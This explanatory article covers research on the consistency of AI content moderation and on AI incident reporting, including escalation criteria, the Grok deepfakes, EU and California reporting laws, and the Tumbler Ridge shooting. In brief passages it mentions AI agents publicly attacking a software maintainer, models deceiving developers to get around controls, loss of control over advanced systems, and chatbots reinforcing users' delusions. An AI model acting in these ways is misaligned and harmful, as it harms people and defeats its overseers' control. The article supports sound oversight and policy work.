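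An annotator who prefers accuracy to reassurance, and can say why, is using discretion properly rather than being arbitrary. The 2025 paper uses "arbitrary" for a choice against the consensus, whereas the 2024 paper uses it for an outcome that depends on something like a random seed. An annotator who always picked the shorter answer would be consistent but still arbitrary in the 2025 sense. The 34% in the first paper and the 28.9% in the second therefore measure different things.

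In both papers, software does work that resembles a judge's, which was also the subject of Machado's USP thesis. The thesis is probably connected with the papers, but the Berkman Klein Center gives only its subject, not its argument. Machado's share in the work is also uncertain. He was one of three equal first authors in 2024 but not one of the four in 2025. As the only lawyer, working with a physicist and engineers, he probably shaped much of the first paper's legal argument.

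### Consistency in newer systems

The classifiers in the 2024 study are now old technology. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes a shift towards moderation by generative language models, which take a policy and a post as input and generate a verdict. Many of these models generate text partly at random, so the random seed can affect each answer as well as training. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that chatbots given the same request could refuse under one seed and comply under another. Responses tended to be more consistent for requests with obviously harmful words and less consistent for requests of several sentences, but both correlations were weak. Because such a system can treat identical cases differently, the comparison to a coin-flipping judge fits it better than it fit the 2024 classifiers.

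A model's verdict on a post can also depend on the other posts in the prompt, since companies often save money by submitting many items at once and asking for a verdict on each. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave five open models 2,000 social media comments to judge for harm and 2,000 student answers to grade, in random batches of 25. Reshuffling the batches changed 11–22% of the decisions but barely affected overall accuracy. One correct student answer passed when graded alone but got only partial credit in two of three batches. Four larger models changed 6–15% of their decisions, so the leading commercial systems, which are probably larger still, may be more consistent.

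Voting helps less here than it did for the older classifiers. Xie and Alanwar had a model judge each batch in nine different orders and took the majority verdict, but 52–60% of the changes remained, partly because each batch still contained the same items. They recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time. The company can avoid most of the extra cost by storing the model's processed copy of the instructions and reusing it for each item.

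## AI incidents and what companies should have to report

Machado currently studies what should happen after an *AI incident*, an event in which an AI system has caused or contributed to harm. In a *near miss*, serious harm almost happens but a safeguard or luck prevents it. Definitions differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. *Escalation* means passing an incident from national handling to international coordination.

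A *standing condition* is a continuing harm spread over many people. No single event marks its start or end, so there is no specific incident to report. For example, a chatbot might reinforce the delusions of a small share of its users every week.

### The case for shared infrastructure

Machado co-wrote *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure*, which The Future Society published in May 2026. The report starts from the premise that general-purpose AI causes harm across borders and that existing ways of sharing information and responding are "inadequate for effective governance", as quoted by the Berkman Klein Center.

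The report proposes a system spread across countries, in which governments, multilateral bodies and the companies building the most advanced models would jointly detect, prepare for and respond to incidents. The system has six pillars, which neither the centre nor The Future Society lists in its summary. The pillars probably overlap with the aims of the organisation's wider campaign, such as common reporting formats and early warning.

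On 20 October 2026, The Future Society announced two articles on how to stop moderate incidents from becoming crises. The articles argue that governments need to detect and respond to incidents quickly at home, and need dedicated channels for sharing warnings with other countries. Machado leads The Future Society's work in this area, but the announcement names no authors, so the articles are not evidence of his views.

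### Eight criteria for escalation

A shared system still needs a rule for which incidents should go through it. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes one and tries it on real cases. Francesca Gomez, who is not the Gomez of the 2024 moderation paper, led the work in a research programme run by Arcadia Impact. Machado is the last author, and the acknowledgements thank him for "mentorship and expert guidance", so he probably supervised the project more than he carried out the analysis.

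The April version had a different title, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, and was mainly about the criteria. The May version, for a workshop at a machine learning conference, puts more weight on the incidents that current rules would miss. The criteria form a sequence:

| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did an AI system help cause the incident? | If not, discard |
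| 2. Scope | Does the law exclude this field, such as military use? | If so, discard |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Did AI give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, did a dangerous model's weights leak, or has the developer lost control of a system? | If so, escalate at once |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? | If so, judge them together |
| 5. Severity | Does any one kind of harm reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | If so, escalate |
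| 6. Spread | Does spread across borders call for international coordination? | If so, escalate, or alert in milder cases |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | If so, escalate |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly averted severe harm reveal a weakness that other systems may share? | If so, alert; if not, discard |

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. *Escalate* means to call for international coordination, *alert* means to share information or offer support, and *discard* means to leave the matter to national authorities or the company.

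Gomez and colleagues ran ten incidents through this sequence. They escalated five:

- a Chinese-linked group's use of Anthropic's coding tool for espionage
- sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok
- psychological harm from chatbots
- a propaganda campaign funded by Russian military intelligence
- the Pravda network of over 280 websites, which planted false stories for AI companies to collect as training data

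Two cases led to an alert. In one, security researchers got into the exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. In the other, an AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The team discarded cases involving an alleged ricin plot in India in which AI's role was unconfirmed, Israel's reported use of AI to select military targets, and a school shooting in Canada.

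The same people wrote the criteria and judged the results, so the exercise shows where the criteria are hard to apply, but not how often they would fail. The cases also overlap, because the Pravda network is part of the Russian campaign. The team discarded what was probably the gravest of the ten cases because it was military, which is odd because the longer version of the paper excludes no field from the framework. The authors suggest a way to refer such cases elsewhere.

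### The Grok deepfakes

In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Some of the victims were children.

The case passes the first two criteria, since Grok made the images and no exclusion applies, but it meets none of the immediate triggers. The team judged the images as a group under the fourth criterion because they share a technical cause, in this case a single model, and fall within the roughly 30 days that the framework allows for linking incidents. One image might score only 2 or 3 for severity, but the authors argue that millions of them together reach 4 or 5.

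The paper contradicts itself on the fifth criterion. Gomez and colleagues write that the case triggered the severity gate once they had grouped the images, but also that no single category of harm reached level 4, which that gate requires. The longer version attributes the escalation to the harm crossing borders, which is a better explanation. Authorities in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations, so the spread was easy to prove. Gomez and colleagues concede there that the severity criterion is "essentially non-functional" for this kind of harm.

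The two versions also state the rule for spread differently. In the longer one, confirmed harm in two countries is enough to escalate a case, however mild the harm. The workshop paper also requires level 4 severity, so under its rule the Grok case would have led only to an alert. But the looser rule could lead to over-reporting, because a minor fault in a popular chatbot can easily harm people in two countries. Officials who receive hundreds of trivial cases may stop reading them carefully.

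A better severity scale would help with both problems. The current scale's upper levels describe tangible losses, which makes distress and loss of dignity hard to score. Several level 3 scores in different categories don't add up to a 4. The scale also treats harm to a child the same as harm to an adult, although nearly 10% of the Grok content that the research group AI Forensics recovered showed minors in sexual activities.

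Escalation alone would not have stopped the images, because regulators already knew about them but lacked a way to act together. The May report addresses that gap. Just Security, a law and policy publication, argues that the global response failed even though the episode was an easy case, since no country protects sexual images of children as free expression.

### What the EU and California laws miss

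The EU AI Act and SB 53, a 2025 California law on developers of the most powerful models, both require companies to report certain serious incidents. Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that would hide incidents from regulators. They found these patterns by comparing the laws with the framework and the test cases. They did not count missed reports, so how often reports are missed is unknown.

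Under SB 53, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. The developer can detect the theft but may never learn what the thieves did with the model. Most of the EU triggers also depend on harm. By contrast, global health rules require a country to notify the World Health Organization of a single case of the most dangerous diseases, such as smallpox. SB 53 has one trigger that doesn't depend on harm, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around controls. Neither law separately requires developers to report near misses.

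**Judging incidents one at a time**  
SB 53 defines its largest harms in terms of "a single incident", and the EU Act has no method for combining related ones, but European banks must add together computer failures that share a root cause. The framework also combines related incidents, within windows of about 30, 60 or 90 days depending on the type of cause. These windows would have closed too early for the Russian campaign, which investigators pieced together months or years after some of the incidents.

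The EU Act covers breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, but an engineer cannot identify one from system logs without a list of those obligations and the signs of a breach. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk with clear numbers (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), but many grave incidents fall below them. The gap is narrower than the workshop paper suggests, because SB 53 also covers any death or injury that results from stolen model weights or loss of control.

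Ongoing harms are hard to fit into rules for reporting incidents. For example, OpenAI has reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people. A rule that escalates any harm found in several countries would be triggered every week, while a rule that waits for a distinct event would never be triggered. The authors propose borrowing from banking supervision, where firms expect some fraud and report it when losses exceed an agreed limit. If the normal rate were 0.07% and the limit 0.09%, a rise to 0.10%, or over 200,000 more people, would trigger a report.

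The last proposal needs agreed categories of harm and continuous measurement, and the industry has neither. Anthropic, for example, measured "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations and found severe forms in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Nobody can compare that with OpenAI's figure, because the two companies measured different things. A tolerance could also make half a million distressed users look acceptable just because their number is stable. Someone other than the companies should therefore set the starting level.

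### Secrecy and political will

The authors acknowledge that ten incidents cannot represent every risk and that other assessors might judge the same incidents differently. They recommend testing the criteria further in exercises with regulators and companies. They warn that public databases depend on English-language news, which makes harm elsewhere easier to miss.

AI companies usually hold the most useful evidence about incidents and have little reason to share it. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), based on expert discussions held under a promise of anonymity, argues that monitoring incidents can supply the evidence needed to identify, refine and enforce red lines, or limits on unacceptable uses and behaviours of AI. However, detailed reports could reveal trade secrets, users' conversations or a weakness that attackers could exploit.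 Gomez and colleagues suggest that companies begin by sharing totals and trends, which would avoid much of this risk. But other developers could not learn from totals how to fix a specific fault, so companies would still need to report the worst incidents confidentially.

Governments may be just as reluctant. A state whose power grid has been attacked may not want rivals to know which defence failed, and a state behind an attack has no reason to help investigate it. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends preparing crisis protocols so that governments don't have to improvise, but accepts that their use would still depend on political will at the time. Similarly, a government could refuse to share a warning about an incident that meets the escalation criteria.

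### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to warn police

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. The shooter had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT months earlier. By Machado's interview with CIVICUS in November, OpenAI faced 38 lawsuits in a US federal court, including one from the province, for failing to warn the police.

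OpenAI says that its systems flagged the account and its staff reviewed and banned it, but that the activity did not meet the company's threshold at the time for referral to police. The company says it would report the same activity under its revised criteria, and that it gave the chat logs to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after a legal request. The plaintiffs allege that some staff wanted to alert the police and that company leaders overruled them.

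Machado thinks the case shows how much depends on a threshold each company sets for itself. He told CIVICUS that OpenAI could change its criteria again, and that its pledge gives no independent body the power to review decisions or impose penalties. The pledge doesn't bind competitors either. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but he points out that it's hard to tell from this number how many credible threats the company missed or how many users it wrongly flagged.

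He wants legislation to set a clear threshold and require human review. Trained threat assessors would handle ambiguous cases, and imminent threats would go directly to the police. Users should know when a company may share their conversations, and people it wrongly flags should be able to seek redress. These safeguards matter because someone who writes about violence may be working on a novel or describing a fear.

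They also matter because real attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of 10 million users intend violence, and a detector catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred flags would be correct. Reviewers would have to separate the real cases from the false ones, and this would be harder if the detector's decisions were as arbitrary as those of the moderation classifiers Machado studied at Harvard.

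Machado does not say where the threshold should be, which is the hardest choice. A law that used OpenAI's old criteria would not have required a warning about the shooter. A much lower threshold might have, but it would also send many more private conversations to the police. Machado recognises this danger and says that any interference with privacy must be lawful, necessary and proportionate, which is similar to the test in his 2024 paper for removing posts.

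In the interview, Machado also discusses risks that referring cases to the police would not address. He says that some of the most serious harms are cumulative, such as repeated automated denials of benefits. In the paper's terms, these would often be standing conditions. He also includes loss of control over the most advanced systems and, citing the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warns that such systems can get around safeguards and deceive people. He says that failures of AI agents that work with little supervision could halt essential services.

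### International escalation and national duties

The Canadian shooting that Gomez and colleagues excluded took place in Tumbler Ridge, which the longer version of their paper names. They list it as incident 1375 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. They excluded it at the first criterion because they saw ChatGPT as a possible means of detecting the attacker but not as a cause of the attack.

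Machado therefore helped write a framework that excludes the case, then used the same case to argue for new legal duties. The two positions are compatible because escalation is for incidents that one country cannot handle alone, whereas a national duty determines what a company must tell the authorities. Canada needed OpenAI to call the police and did not need other governments to coordinate a response to this threat.

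The case did have a cross-border side. After the shooting, OpenAI had to ask provincial officials to help it contact the federal police, and British Columbia obtained the chat logs only by suing. But a standing police contact and clear rules on evidence would deal with both problems without an international response.

The decision to discard the case also depends on its facts. If a court found that ChatGPT had encouraged the attack, AI would have been a cause, and eight deaths would probably count as severe. The longer version would then escalate the case on severity alone, even if Canada could manage it. The workshop paper's stricter rule handles the Grok case badly but works better here, because it also requires cross-border spread and so would not escalate the case.

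National reporting duties can cover failures of AI systems as well as dangerous users. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require developers to make a documented case, before releasing an advanced model, that it does not threaten national security. They would then have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering any event that weakened that case, even if nobody had been hurt. The Future Society has also called for a US incident database, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), which compares the proposed database with existing federal systems for aviation and medical devices. Such schemes would help regulators learn from faulty systems, but they might not have helped in Tumbler Ridge, where the software flagged the shooter's account and OpenAI decided not to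 call the police.
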